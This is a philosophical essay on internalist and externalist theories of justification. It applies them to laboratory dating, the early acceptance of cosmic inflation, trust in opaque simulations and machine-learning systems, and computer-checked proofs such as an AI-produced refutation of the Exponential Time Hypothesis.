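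Bayesians can go further and put the method into the calculation. Suppose that a fifth of the hearths in Ana's region are prehistoric, and that a reliable laboratory gives a prehistoric date to 95% of those and to 5% of the others. When she gets a prehistoric date, her credence that her hearth is prehistoric should rise from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 83%.

If the laboratory dated somebody else's sample, the report tells her nothing, and her credence should stay at 20%. If she thinks there is a probability *s* that this happened, and the other samples come from hearths like hers, her credence should be

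(1 − *s*) × 83% + *s* × 20%.

An evidentialist may conclude that the method has no separate job. Whatever matters about it is in the evidence, and actual reliability adds nothing.

There are two replies. First, the formula doesn't specify where its numbers come from. If the 95% and 5% are Ana's estimates, the calculation is internal to her, but if they are the laboratory's real error rates, it isn't. Second, someone still has to do the calculation. Conee and Feldman say that a person whose evidence entails a conclusion isn't justified in believing it until she learns of the connection. Goldman answers that learning a principle of logic or probability doesn't help her until she applies it, which she may do well or as badly as Shirley. However much we add to the evidence, some step from it to the conclusion remains, so the division holds for inference. It is less clear for instruments, because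 nearly everything about an instrument can be treated either as a premise or as part of the process.

Doubts about a method show how closely the two roles interact. Suppose Ana hears a false but believable rumour that her laboratory has been mixing up samples. Nothing has changed at the laboratory, but if the rumour makes a mix-up 50% probable for her, her credence should fall from 83% to about 51%, and she is no longer justified in believing that the hearth is prehistoric.

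Goldman is reluctant to accept this kind of result. He imagines Ichabod, who, like Sally, has forgotten his excellent evidence for a claim he still believes. A psychologist then falsely persuades him that his memory has become poor. Goldman suggests that Ichabod may be unjustified only in believing that his belief *is* justified, which doesn't strictly imply that the belief itself is unjustified. But he concedes that the doubt may override the belief's good history, and Ana's case supports this concession. The report is her only reason to believe the date, so a doubt about whether it concerns her charcoal is also a doubt about the date.

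On Comesaña's original fourth clause, Ana's justification depends on whether people who believe a date on the basis of both a report and a rumour like hers are usually right. If such rumours are nearly always false, these people are usually right and Ana stays justified, which is odd because she has no idea that the rumours are worthless. With evidential probability, her justification depends instead on how credible the rumour is given her evidence. That seems right, and it suggests that even a reliabilist should judge defeaters by what the researcher has reason to think. Reasons and reliability then play unequal parts on the strict hybrid, since misleading evidence can take away the justification that Ana's reliable laboratory helped to give her but cannot give Ben the justification that his laboratory fails to provide.

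### Two objections to requiring both

A pure internalist will ask what Ben ought to think. The strict hybrid implies that he isn't justified in believing the date. But he would hardly be justified in disbelieving it, and suspending judgment would mean ignoring excellent evidence. If no attitude is justified for him, the theory seems to require something impossible.

Defenders of the strict hybrid can answer with Goldman's two dimensions. Believing the date fits Ben's evidence, so it is the best attitude available to him, but it isn't fully justified because the report had nothing to do with his hearth. This answer is reasonable, and it fits how laboratories handle mix-ups. They withdraw the affected dates, including those nobody had reason to question, without accusing their customers of reasoning badly. Internalists can say that laboratories withdraw the dates because everyone now has a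 defeater. They may also think the answer gives them most of what they wanted, since it implies that Ben should believe exactly what his evidence supports. Hallam's hybrid is closer to their view, because it counts Ben as justified, though less so than Ana.

Pure externalists object to the other half of the requirement. They can agree that Cleo is unjustified without asking her for reasons. Choosing a laboratory by its logo is an unreliable way to acquire a method, and Goldman's 1986 theory already excluded methods acquired like that. On this view, reading blind tests matters because people who read them usually end up with good laboratories. Externalists can add that some justified beliefs seem to need no conscious evidence. Goldman reports Lyons's example of blind people who can detect walls and chairs in their way without any accompanying sensation. They tend to think they feel the obstacles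 through the skin of their faces, but they are hearing faint echoes. Lyons considers their beliefs justified.

The strict hybrid can allow this if it requires reasons only for learned methods, such as dating charcoal, and not for basic abilities, such as hearing. Without that limit, it would face the problem of the criterion, and nobody would be justified in believing anything.

A fifth amateur, Eve, compared the laboratories' blind tests years ago, picked a reliable one, and has since forgotten how she chose it. Externalists will say that she is justified in believing the date, and it is hard to disagree, since she would be no more likely to be right if she remembered. But she can't answer a reviewer who asks why anyone should trust that laboratory. Alston's point about challenge and response has more force here than for private beliefs, because other people will rely on a published date.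 Eve would have to look up the blind tests again before publishing, which would give her the reasons that the strict hybrid requires.

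## Can a method justify a theory before new data arrive?

Each of the archaeologists had new data, the laboratory's report, but scientists sometimes accept a theory without new data. In the early 1980s cosmologists quickly adopted the theory of inflation, according to which the universe expanded extremely fast in its first fraction of a second, although no observation favoured it over the theory they already had. Precise measurements that fit its predictions came about twenty years later. If the early adopters were justified, their justification must have come from applying their method to facts they already knew.

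### The horizon and flatness problems

The older theory, the hot big bang model, describes a universe that began hot and dense and has expanded and cooled ever since. It correctly predicted the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation that has been travelling through space since about 380,000 years after the big bang. But two features of the universe puzzled cosmologists.

First, the radiation has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000. Things usually reach the same temperature by exchanging heat, but according to the model, the regions that sent us this radiation from opposite sides of the sky were too far apart for even light to have passed between them. This difficulty, called the horizon problem, leaves only the explanation that the universe began almost perfectly uniform.

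Second, space is very nearly flat, so the angles of even an enormous triangle add up to 180 degrees. Space is flat only if the universe has a critical density, and in the young universe any departure from that density doubled each time the universe's age doubled. The flatness problem is that the density one second after the big bang had to match the critical value to about one part in 10¹⁶ for space to be as flat as it is now.

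In 1981 Alan Guth proposed that space had briefly stretched at an accelerating rate, by a factor of at least about 10²⁶, according to Azhar's *Effective field theories as a novel probe of fine-tuning of cosmic inflation* (2019). Before the stretching, everything we can now see lay in a region small enough for its temperature to even out. The stretching also flattened space, much as inflating a balloon flattens any small patch of its surface. Wolf and Duerr (2023), in *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation*, give the formula for curvature:

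Ω_k = k / (aH)²,

where *k* depends on the type of curvature, *a* is the scale of the universe and *H* is its expansion rate. During inflation *H* hardly changes, so if *a* grows by a factor of 10²⁶, the curvature falls by a factor of 10⁵². Space could have started out with almost any curvature and still look flat today.

The hot big bang model fits the observations if the universe started in the right state, so neither problem was a conflict with observation. Cosmologists objected that the explanation was fragile, since a slightly different start would have led to a very different universe.

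Within two years of Guth's proposal, theorists realised that inflation would also stretch tiny quantum fluctuations into ripples in the density of matter, from which galaxies could grow. They predicted that the ripples would be almost equally strong at all sizes. The COBE satellite detected ripples in the background radiation in the early 1990s, and later, more precise measurements by the WMAP and Planck satellites matched the predicted pattern.

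### Methodological luck

McCoy (2019), in *Epistemic Justification and Methodological Luck in Inflationary Cosmology*, argues from this history that solving explanatory problems can justify a theory:

1. Cosmologists accepted inflation because it solved explanatory problems, before any observation distinguished it from the hot big bang model.
2. Observations later confirmed new predictions that theorists derived from it.
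3. If only agreement with data justifies a theory, this success was *methodological luck*, meaning that cosmologists achieved it by a method no better than guessing.
4. That much luck is implausible.
5. So solving explanatory problems was a reliable method, and it justified trust in inflation before the new data arrived.

McCoy gives two arguments for the fourth step. The first is that inflation is so central to modern cosmology that attributing its success to luck would cast doubt on the methods of a very successful science. The second is that the ripples could have had countless other patterns, so a guess would almost certainly have been wrong.

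McCoy argues against two kinds of empiricist. Simple empiricists hold that a theory is justified if it fits the known observations. Predictivists also require successful new predictions. The table compares their readings of the history with McCoy's.

| Reading | Inflation in the early 1980s | Why cosmologists adopted it | Inflation after the precise measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple empiricism | As justified as the hot big bang model | Practical or social reasons | Justified, but no more than a hot big bang model with the right ripples added by hand |
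| Predictivism | Unjustified | Practical or social reasons | Justified by its predictions |
| McCoy's view | Justified by the problems it solved | It was already justified enough | Better justified |

For predictivists, then, the new data provided all of inflation's justification, while for McCoy they added to the justification it already had. The data could still test inflation in a way that the solved problems couldn't. Guth knew that the background radiation was uniform when he devised the theory, but nobody knew the exact pattern of the ripples, so measuring them could have produced evidence against it.

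McCoy's argument is externalist in form. McCoy doesn't explain why solving explanatory problems should lead to successful theories, and uses measurements from after 2000 as evidence that the method was already reliable in 1981. Cosmologists in 1981 couldn't have had those measurements among their reasons. Reliabilists can still accept the measurements as evidence of earlier reliability, since a thermometer that passes a test today was probably accurate yesterday. Internalists who think the early adopters were justified have to say that the theory's better explanation was already a good reason to trust it.

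The argument also partly avoids the circularity of using inference to the best explanation to defend itself, because McCoy uses later observations as an independent check on the method. But concluding that the method is reliable because luck is an implausible explanation of its success is itself an inference to the best explanation.

### Does one success show that the method is reliable?

McCoy acknowledges that inflation is only one case. Philosophers discuss it because it succeeded. Suppose scientists accept 50 theories because they solve explanatory problems, and each has only a 5% chance of later success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A success picked out afterwards would therefore tell us little about the method. To estimate its reliability, we would need to count the failures too.

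Many theories that explained a seemingly brute fact have turned out to be wrong. In 1596 Johannes Kepler offered an ingenious but mistaken explanation of why there were six planets with roughly the spacing they have. He fitted the five regular solids between their orbits. Other astronomers could have treated the number of planets as a brute fact, just as one can treat the universe's uniform start as one. A closer parallel is the simplest grand unified theory, part of the physics that inspired Guth. It treats three of the basic forces as one, and it explained why the charges of the proton and the electron balance exactly. It also implied that protons decay, but experiments in the 1980s ruled out the rate it predicted.

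A method can also be much better than guessing and still not be reliable enough to justify belief. If a guess has one chance in 1,000 of being right and a theory chosen because it solves explanatory problems has one chance in ten, the method is 100 times better than guessing. When such a theory succeeds, its success isn't just luck. Yet nine out of ten theories the method recommends are false, and Goldman's minimum truth ratio was above one half. McCoy says that explanatory methods need only be better than guessing to count as methods at all. That may be right, but it doesn't show that cosmologists were justified in accepting inflation.

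The ripples were also less surprising than the fourth step suggests. In the early 1970s several cosmologists, including Edward Harrison, Yakov Zeldovich and James Peebles, had proposed ripples equally strong at all sizes, because galaxies had to grow from something. McCoy replies that these cosmologists assumed the pattern without deriving it, so an empiricist would have to call their success lucky too. But the observation that galaxies exist had already narrowed the possibilities. Inflation also offered an explanation of where the ripples came from, and its simpler models predicted a slight departure from equal strength, which later measurements found.

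It is disputed whether inflation solves the two problems. McCoy's 2015 paper *Does inflation solve the hot big bang model's fine-tuning problems?* argues that every interpretation of them either has difficulties or is one on which inflation isn't the solution. Cosmologists often call a uniform, flat beginning improbable, but calculating its probability requires weighing infinitely many possible beginnings, and the answer depends on arbitrary choices. Roger Penrose and others argue that inflation itself needs a very special beginning. McCoy's later paper assumes that some better interpretation will work, perhaps one based on how fragile the old explanation was. If none does, cosmologists adopted inflation for a bad reason, and its later success looks lucky after all.

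One could reply that the relevant method is to accept theories that *seem* to solve explanatory problems. A reliabilist can count this method as reliable even if some of the solutions are illusory. But this broader method would also cover Kepler's solids, so its record is likely to be worse.

### Worth pursuing or worth believing?

Cosmologists in the 1980s may have been justified in working on inflation before they were justified in believing it. Wolf and Duerr use Larry Laudan's distinction between *pursuing* a theory, by developing and testing it, and *accepting* it. They argue that inflation was worth pursuing because it offered deeper explanations, unified cosmology with particle physics, and could be tested. They compare the decision to a cost-benefit analysis. Spending years testing a theory that will probably fail can be sensible if the theory would be very valuable if true.

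McCoy would object that if explanatory merit gives no reason to expect success, inflation's success is still unexplained. But the pursuit view is compatible with explanatory merit giving some reason to expect success. On the figures above, it raises a theory's chances from one in 1,000 to one in ten. That makes the theory worth years of work and its success less surprising, but it isn't enough to justify believing the theory. McCoy's premises support this conclusion better than the stronger one that the theory is worth believing. McCoy might not object much to the weaker conclusion, because the paper is about trust in a theory's "viability" and allows for degrees of trust.

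Some cosmologists believed in inflation as well as pursuing it. Andrei Linde, one of its founders, recalled in 2008 that some of them thought it explained so much that "it had to be correct". If the pursuit view is right, they were overconfident, even though things turned out well for them. Wolf and Duerr have the impression that most physicists working on inflation care mainly about whether it is worth pursuing, but they admit they haven't polled them.

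### Evidence about the research field

Dawid and McCoy, in *Testability and Viability*, think cosmologists may already have good reason to believe in inflation, but not just because its models fit the data. Inflation is a family of theories whose models typically attribute the expansion to a field called the *inflaton*, and theorists can choose how the field's energy depends on its strength. By 2014 one survey had listed 74 kinds of single-field model. In the mid-1990s, when astronomers could find only about a third of the matter needed to make space flat, some theorists even built inflationary models of a curved universe. Because inflation can be adjusted to fit so many different observations, its fit with the data is only weak evidence for it.

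If the measurements alone don't strongly confirm inflation, the second step of McCoy's earlier argument is in doubt, and there may be no great success for empiricists to attribute to luck.

Dawid and McCoy's solution is to bring in facts about the research field:

- Scientists have searched hard for rival theories and found none that works (the *no-alternatives argument*).
- Earlier theories in the field that seemed to have no rivals usually passed later tests (the *meta-inductive argument*).
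- The theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain, as inflation does with the ripples (the *unexpected explanation argument*).

These facts can make ordinary data count for more. Suppose a cosmologist is 20% confident in inflation, and that the data she obtains had only a 5% probability even if inflation is true. If they were equally probable without inflation, her credence should stay at 20%. But if a long and fruitless search for rivals convinces her that they had only a 0.5% probability without inflation, it should rise to

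(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.005) ≈ 71%.

An internalist can accept this argument, because a cosmologist can know these facts and cite them as reasons. But it does little to justify the early adopters of inflation, because in 1981 nobody had yet spent years looking for rivals to the theory.

Dawid and McCoy leave it to physicists to judge how strong the three arguments are. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, finds only the third convincing. Inflation does have rivals, such as bouncing cosmologies, in which the universe contracted slowly before it began to expand. This would also have made it flat and uniform, though many of these theories need complicated additions to work. Wolf also contrasts inflation with the Higgs field, which physicists trusted for decades before they detected its particle in 2012. The standard theory of particles needed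 something like the Higgs field to be consistent and agree with observation, whereas the hot big bang model does not need inflation in this way.

The no-alternatives argument has another weakness. Once most cosmologists had adopted inflation, fewer looked for rivals. Koberinski and Smeenk note in *Establishing a Theory of Inflationary Cosmology* that nobody has studied the alternatives in as much detail as inflation. The shortage of good rivals may therefore be partly a result of inflation's early acceptance, which would make it weaker evidence that the acceptance was right.

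Koberinski and Smeenk compare inflation to the theory of molecules as it stood around 1900, when it explained a great deal but relied on doubtful assumptions, such as that molecules are spherical. Between 1908 and about 1913, physicists measured the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance in several independent ways, and the results agreed. Cosmologists have no comparable set of measurements for inflation. Inflation could still be true without them, as the theory of molecules was in 1900.

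### What measurements show in 2025 and 2026

Cosmologists test inflationary models mainly with two numbers. The *spectral index*, n_s, would be exactly 1 if the ripples were equally strong at all sizes. The *tensor-to-scalar ratio*, r, is the strength of gravitational waves from the early universe relative to that of the density ripples. Inflation produces such waves, which would leave a faint twisting pattern in the polarisation of the background radiation.

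Nobody has detected primordial gravitational waves. In 2014 the BICEP2 team at the South Pole announced a detection, with a tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, of about 0.2. But they had observed at only one frequency, and Planck's maps at higher frequencies showed that dust in our own galaxy could account for the whole signal (*Update on the Physics of the Cosmic Microwave Background (2015-2025)*, 2026). In *Inflation at the End of 2025*, Balkenhol, Camphuis and colleagues (2025) combine data from several telescopes and find that r is below 0.034 with 95% confidence. The official limit from BICEP2's successors is 0.036, which *The Simons Observatory* (2026) still lists as the strictest.

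From the background radiation alone, Balkenhol and colleagues find that n_s is 0.9682 ± 0.0032, about ten standard errors below 1. This fits the slight departure from equal strength that simple models of inflation predict. Adding distances from the DESI galaxy survey raises the figure to 0.9728 ± 0.0029, a small change that makes a large difference to which models fit. The table shows how far each model's prediction lies from the data, in standard deviations.

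| Model | Background radiation only | With DESI |
|---|---|---|
| Starobinsky's model of 1980, which modifies gravity | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Higgs inflation, in which the Higgs field is the inflaton | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Energy proportional to roughly the cube root of the field's strength | 2.0 | Less than 2 |
| Closest model whose energy rises ever more steeply with the field's strength | 4.8 | 3.9 |

The last row includes many of the simplest textbook models, which do badly either way. It would be rash to reject Starobinsky's model based on the second column. As *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026) explains, galaxy distances don't measure n_s directly. They affect its estimated value only through other quantities, such as the density of matter, and the two kinds of data disagree about those quantities by 2.8 standard deviations. Balkenhol and colleagues warn that the disagreement could be due to chance,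 errors in the data or a fault in the standard model of cosmology. The distances they report between each model and the data also assume a particular duration of inflation for that model. Another family of inflationary models can match either value of n_s, which is the flexibility that worries Dawid and McCoy.

According to *SPT-3G+* (2026), telescopes at the South Pole should reduce the uncertainty in r from 0.009 to about 0.001 with data collected through 2034. That would be precise enough to test Starobinsky's model and Higgs inflation, which both predict values of roughly 0.003 to 0.005, depending on how long inflation lasted. If the telescopes detected no waves, the result would count heavily against those two models, but models that predict weaker waves would survive. A detection would count against the simplest bouncing theories, though *Phase-resolved field-space distance criteria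 in ekpyrotic, bouncing and cyclic cosmologies* (2026) notes that some others could accommodate it. Wolf thinks that waves with the right detailed properties would put inflation in much the same position as the Higgs field before 2012, because the hot big bang model has no known way of producing them.

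## Can researchers justifiably rely on a method they cannot inspect?

Cosmologists use computer programs to calculate the pattern each model of inflation predicts in the background radiation. They know the equations, but nobody follows every step of the calculation. Researchers who use a trained neural network may not even know which features of the data led to its answer. If justification requires reasons that a person can grasp, it is unclear whether anyone is justified in believing such results.

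### Epistemic opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know everything in it that is relevant to justifying its results. It is *essentially* opaque to her if human limits prevent her from knowing all of this. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two ways she can lack this knowledge. She may have no access to the steps, perhaps because the computer discards them as it goes, or she may have access but be unable to check them all. Checking a simulation's million billion operations at one per second would take over 30 million years.

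Julian Newman objects that well-designed software isn't opaque, because it consists of modules that programmers can correct separately. Modules help, since someone who knows how a component works needn't retrace it each time. But they also hide details from their users, so good engineering creates some opacity. A neural network is even harder to inspect, because nobody designed its millions of numerical weights one by one.

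Opacity is a serious problem for internalists who think that a researcher must be able to reconstruct how a result follows from the inputs. On that view, hardly anyone is justified in believing the output of a large simulation. But internalists can require less. We can't follow how our own brains recognise a face, yet few internalists conclude that we aren't justified in believing we have seen a friend. For instruments, Schechter required only an independently justified belief that the instrument is reliable. A researcher could have such a belief about a program she can't follow, if something other than the program's inner workings can support it.

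### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapt Goldman's theory to computer simulations and call their version *computational reliabilism*. They hold that a researcher's belief is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't have to inspect the computation or first show that the simulation is reliable.

Durán and Formanek think that a theory that stopped there couldn't explain why scientists put so much effort into testing simulations. They therefore add that a researcher who considers a testing procedure reliable must give reasons for thinking so. For example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation starts from a random arrangement of people. If the program that generates the arrangement doesn't make it random, the results are untrustworthy however good the rest of the simulation is. So researchers need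 to test the generator too, and they need reasons for considering those tests reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

They name four sources of reliability:

- *Verification and validation*: verification checks that the program solves the model's equations correctly, and validation checks that its results match measurements.
- *Robustness analysis*: researchers build several different models and look for results they all share.
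- *A history of successes and failures*: programmers keep techniques that have worked and drop those that haven't.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether the results are plausible.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first is technical performance, such as a low error rate. The second is scientific practice, including how well the algorithm incorporates established knowledge. The third is social scrutiny, including the debates and replications through which a community accepts or rejects results.

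Durán and Formanek's main example is Marco Ajelli and colleagues' comparison of two simulations of an epidemic of a flu-like illness. One, called GLEaM, divides the world into small cells, assigns each to its closest airport, and uses census and airline data to move people around. The other represents individual Italians and their contacts. The technical indicators are good because, starting from the same conditions, the two simulations put the epidemic's peak at almost the same time, although GLEaM infected 5% to 10% more people. The scientific indicators are also good. Both models use detailed population data, and experts expected GLEaM's epidemic to be larger because it assumes that people within a population mix evenly. Real people keep meeting the same few contacts, and those already infected can't be infected again. Ajelli and colleagues also published the comparison, which lets other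 epidemiologists challenge it.

Durán and Formanek conclude from the simulations' agreement that researchers have good reason to believe what the simulations imply about the timing of an epidemic. Agreement alone doesn't justify that conclusion. It is evidence that the timing doesn't depend on how the models differ, but the simulations would also agree if they shared a mistake, such as a wrong incubation period, just as two laboratories with the same faulty pH meter would. Researchers could find such a mistake only by validating the simulations against real epidemics.

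### Are the indicators reasons?

Durán presents computational reliabilism as externalist and contrasts it with *transparency*, which justifies an output by showing how the algorithm produced it. Durán calls transparency internal because it concerns the algorithm's inner workings. But the code is outside the researcher's mind, just as the reagent is outside the analyst's. Her memory that the simulation matched a past epidemic, by contrast, is internal.

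The duplicates test shows more clearly that the theory is externalist. Suppose two epidemiologists know the same indicators, but one's copy of the program has a bug that no test has exposed. On Durán's definition, an output is justified only if a reliable algorithm produced it, so one epidemiologist can be justified when the other isn't. Yet either of them can give a sceptical colleague reasons by citing the indicators. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, say something similar about one indicator, a record of a person and an AI system doing better together than either alone. They call it "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it is evidence of reliability but isn't what reliability consists in.

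So the position is externalist about believing the output and partly internalist about claiming that the method is reliable. It leaves open whether users need to have the reasons. A student who picks a well-tested simulation because she likes its graphics satisfies the definition, just as Cleo satisfied process reliabilism when she picked a good laboratory by its logo. To exclude the student, Durán would have to require users to know some of the indicators, which would produce a hybrid view. Ferrario and colleagues face the same choice about patients. On their definition, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis if a reliable combination of doctor and AI system produced it. But they also want the theory to help patients decide when to accept a diagnosis, which requires patients to have evidence of reliability.

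### Does past accuracy carry over?

An algorithm can be accurate where researchers tested it and fail elsewhere. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, succeeded in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán replies that an algorithm may be only locally reliable, and that it stops counting as reliable if it keeps failing. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't help the first doctors who use the system in a new country.

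Accuracy may be enough for reliabilists to call a belief justified, but *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) suggests that knowledge also requires *safety*, which means roughly that the belief couldn't easily have been false. To support safe beliefs, an algorithm has to be robust, so that small changes in its input don't lead it to the wrong answer. Researchers can test for this before they move a system to a new hospital, for instance by altering the brightness of the scans, but such tests cover only the changes that someone thought to try.

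### Are the indicators good guides?

Durán's cautionary example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from about 1,850 ID photos. Given a random criminal's photo and a random non-criminal's, the network ranked the criminal's higher 95.4% of the time. Durán treats this as about 95% accuracy, though the two measures are not strictly the same. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it hadn't simply memorised the photos. Durán holds that however accurate the network is, its output doesn't justify anyone in believing that someone is a criminal, because it ignores everything researchers know about crime.

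The verdict is right, but it is hard to reconcile with Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are mostly true. If a highly accurate network can't justify beliefs, then something other than reliability matters. Reliabilists can explain the verdict more simply by pointing to the base rate. About two in five of the people in Wu and Zhang's photos were criminals. In a town where only one person in 100 is a criminal, a network that was right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else would still be wrong about 84% of the people it flagged. On this view, background knowledge about crime matters because it helps researchers predict where accuracy will fall.

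Indicators can also conflict. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) considers what to do when a doctor and a machine-learning system disagree. If one defers to whichever is more reliable, the answer can depend on how broadly one compares them. For example, the system might do better over all patients, but the doctor might do better with rare conditions. Computational reliabilism includes no rule for choosing between these comparisons, which is the generality problem again.

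Some indicators of reliability, such as having an expert review an algorithm's output, are weaker than they sound. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of over 100 studies in which, on prediction tasks, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone. Durán accepts that no indicator guarantees reliability, that researchers may replace old indicators with better ones, and that the theory gives no rule for weighing them. Researchers therefore have to test the indicators too, by checking whether methods that score well on them are right more often.

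### Do users need explanations?

Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which was accurate for the patients in the records. Doctors expected the model to compare patients who receive the same care, but hospitals tend to treat pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively. A doctor who sent these patients home because of the prediction would remove the care that had made it accurate. Knowing how the model used asthma to predict risk revealed this problem, which more testing on old records wouldn't have done.

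Durán can fairly count the doctors' objection as one of the social indicators, but they could hardly have raised it without knowing something about how the model reached its predictions. Durán also argues that explaining an output doesn't justify it, because it is circular to defend a network's answer by citing the functions that produced it. Someone could learn that Wu and Zhang's network relies on the curve of a person's mouth and still have no reason to believe its outputs, but she would have an excellent reason to distrust them. Explanations can therefore provide defeaters even when they can't provide justification. Patients may also be owed an explanation for moral reasons, such as being able to contest a decision, which a theory of justification doesn't address.

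Many explanations of a program's output come from a second program that approximates the first. One such program, LIME, might list sneezing and a headache as the main factors behind a diagnosis of flu, and the absence of fatigue as a factor against it. Durán acknowledges in a note that a defender of these after-the-fact methods could say they give people reasons by connecting an output to features that experts recognise as relevant.

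Critics doubt that the approximations are accurate. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh 2024) reports a proof that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves. Oh still defends the methods, arguing that scientists can use an imperfect explanation to form a hypothesis about the world and then test it.

This defence works best if we separate two things a doctor might learn from LIME. The first is that the patient is sneezing and has a headache, which is a reason to suspect flu whether or not the network used those symptoms. The second is that the network relied on them, which is a reason to trust the network only if LIME's description of it is correct. Oh classifies after-the-fact methods as externalist, and that fits the second, which depends on LIME's reliability. The first can satisfy an internalist. Similarly, when the BenevolentAI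 system suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib for COVID-19, it displayed the drug's links to proteins that help the virus enter cells. Researchers could assess those links and test the drug without trusting the search that found it.

### Computer proof

Mathematicians have relied on opaque computations too. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the infinitely many possible maps to a finite list of cases, which a computer took over 1,000 hours to check, according to Scientific American's *How a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*.

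In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that a proof should be *surveyable*, so that mathematicians can check it for themselves, and that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem. He argued that mathematicians who accepted it were relying partly on an experiment, running a computer and seeing what it reported, so their justification was partly empirical.

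It is less clear that this makes the justification worse. Alfred Kempe published a surveyable proof of the same theorem in 1879, and Quanta Magazine (2023) reports that mathematicians accepted it for over a decade before learning it was wrong. Appel and Haken's procedure also contained an error, which they later corrected. Both kinds of proof depend on fallible checking by people or machines.

Mathematicians have since found a better way to use machines, which is to write the proof in a formal language and have a *proof checker* test every step against fixed rules of logic. It doesn't matter how anyone found the proof or how long it is. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* describes such a proof of the four-colour theorem. People still have to trust the checker and read the formal statement to make sure it expresses the theorem they have in mind.

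The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 illustrates both points. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of making *n* variables true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions three variables. Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that no algorithm can do fundamentally better: for some constant *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. OpenAI's AI proved this false by constructing an algorithm whose exponent, ignoring constants, is

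*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any *c*, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when *n* is 65,536 and still 1/2 when *n* is about 10⁷⁷. Nobody could have discovered that it approaches zero by timing the algorithm on examples. A claim like this needs a proof, whereas researchers can come to trust an epidemic simulation because of its track record.

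OpenAI released a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, but it establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who cites the paper's exact figure is relying on more than the Lean proof shows. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he hadn't verified the proof himself, but that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast". Reliabilists and internalists can both count him as justified, whether or not he followed the original argument. Reliabilists can say that proof checking is reliable, and internalists can point to his reasons, which included the Lean proof, a separate paper from Anthropic and two simpler proofs that other researchers had already posted.

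The result also changed what researchers were justified in believing about other problems. They had used the hypothesis to argue, for example, that no algorithm can find a group of *k* mutually connected points in a network much faster than the obvious search. Fortnow notes that such conclusions may still be true. The refutation is an undercutting rather than a rebutting defeater for them.

### Justification and understanding

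The page for Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) records that the result has a Lean proof, and also carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". These are compatible, because a person can be fully justified in believing a theorem without understanding why it is true.

Researchers wanted to understand the result as well as know that it was true. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, without aiming for the best bound, and Fortnow recommends O'Donnell's to anyone who wants to understand the result. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof a month later. These proofs gave people another way to check the theorem, but it hardly needed one after a Lean proof, so their main value is that people can follow them.

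Understanding lets a person work out things that aren't stated in the theorem. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because translating it into 3-SAT requires too many extra variables. Suppose a problem of size *n* needs *n*² variables. The algorithm's exponent is then *n*² times a slowly shrinking fraction, which is far larger than the exponent in the roughly 2ⁿ steps that existing methods take. Someone who knew only that a checker had accepted the refutation might wrongly expect every hard problem to have become easier.

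More than twenty years after Appel and Haken's proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood", although he had helped to find a shorter proof. According to *Proofs Versus Experiments*, some early critics complained that the original proof lacked structure and elegance. Their complaint is about understanding, and it could be correct even if nobody had any reason to doubt the theorem.

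Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that only internalist justification produces knowledge, and that relying on accurate AI answers discourages people from understanding things for themselves. The first claim is too strong if it means that Fortnow didn't know the hypothesis was false until he had worked through a proof. But Hila also allows people to assess a source's reliability when they can't assess a claim directly, as Fortnow did. The worry about understanding is more plausible, though these complexity theorists responded to an AI proof by looking for proofs they could explain, and Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively in their search.

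A lack of understanding is also less dangerous in mathematics than in medicine. A proved theorem holds in every case it covers, so a mathematician can safely apply it without knowing why it is true. The pneumonia model had no such guarantee. A doctor who didn't know why it rated patients with asthma as low risk couldn't tell when the rating would stop being accurate.
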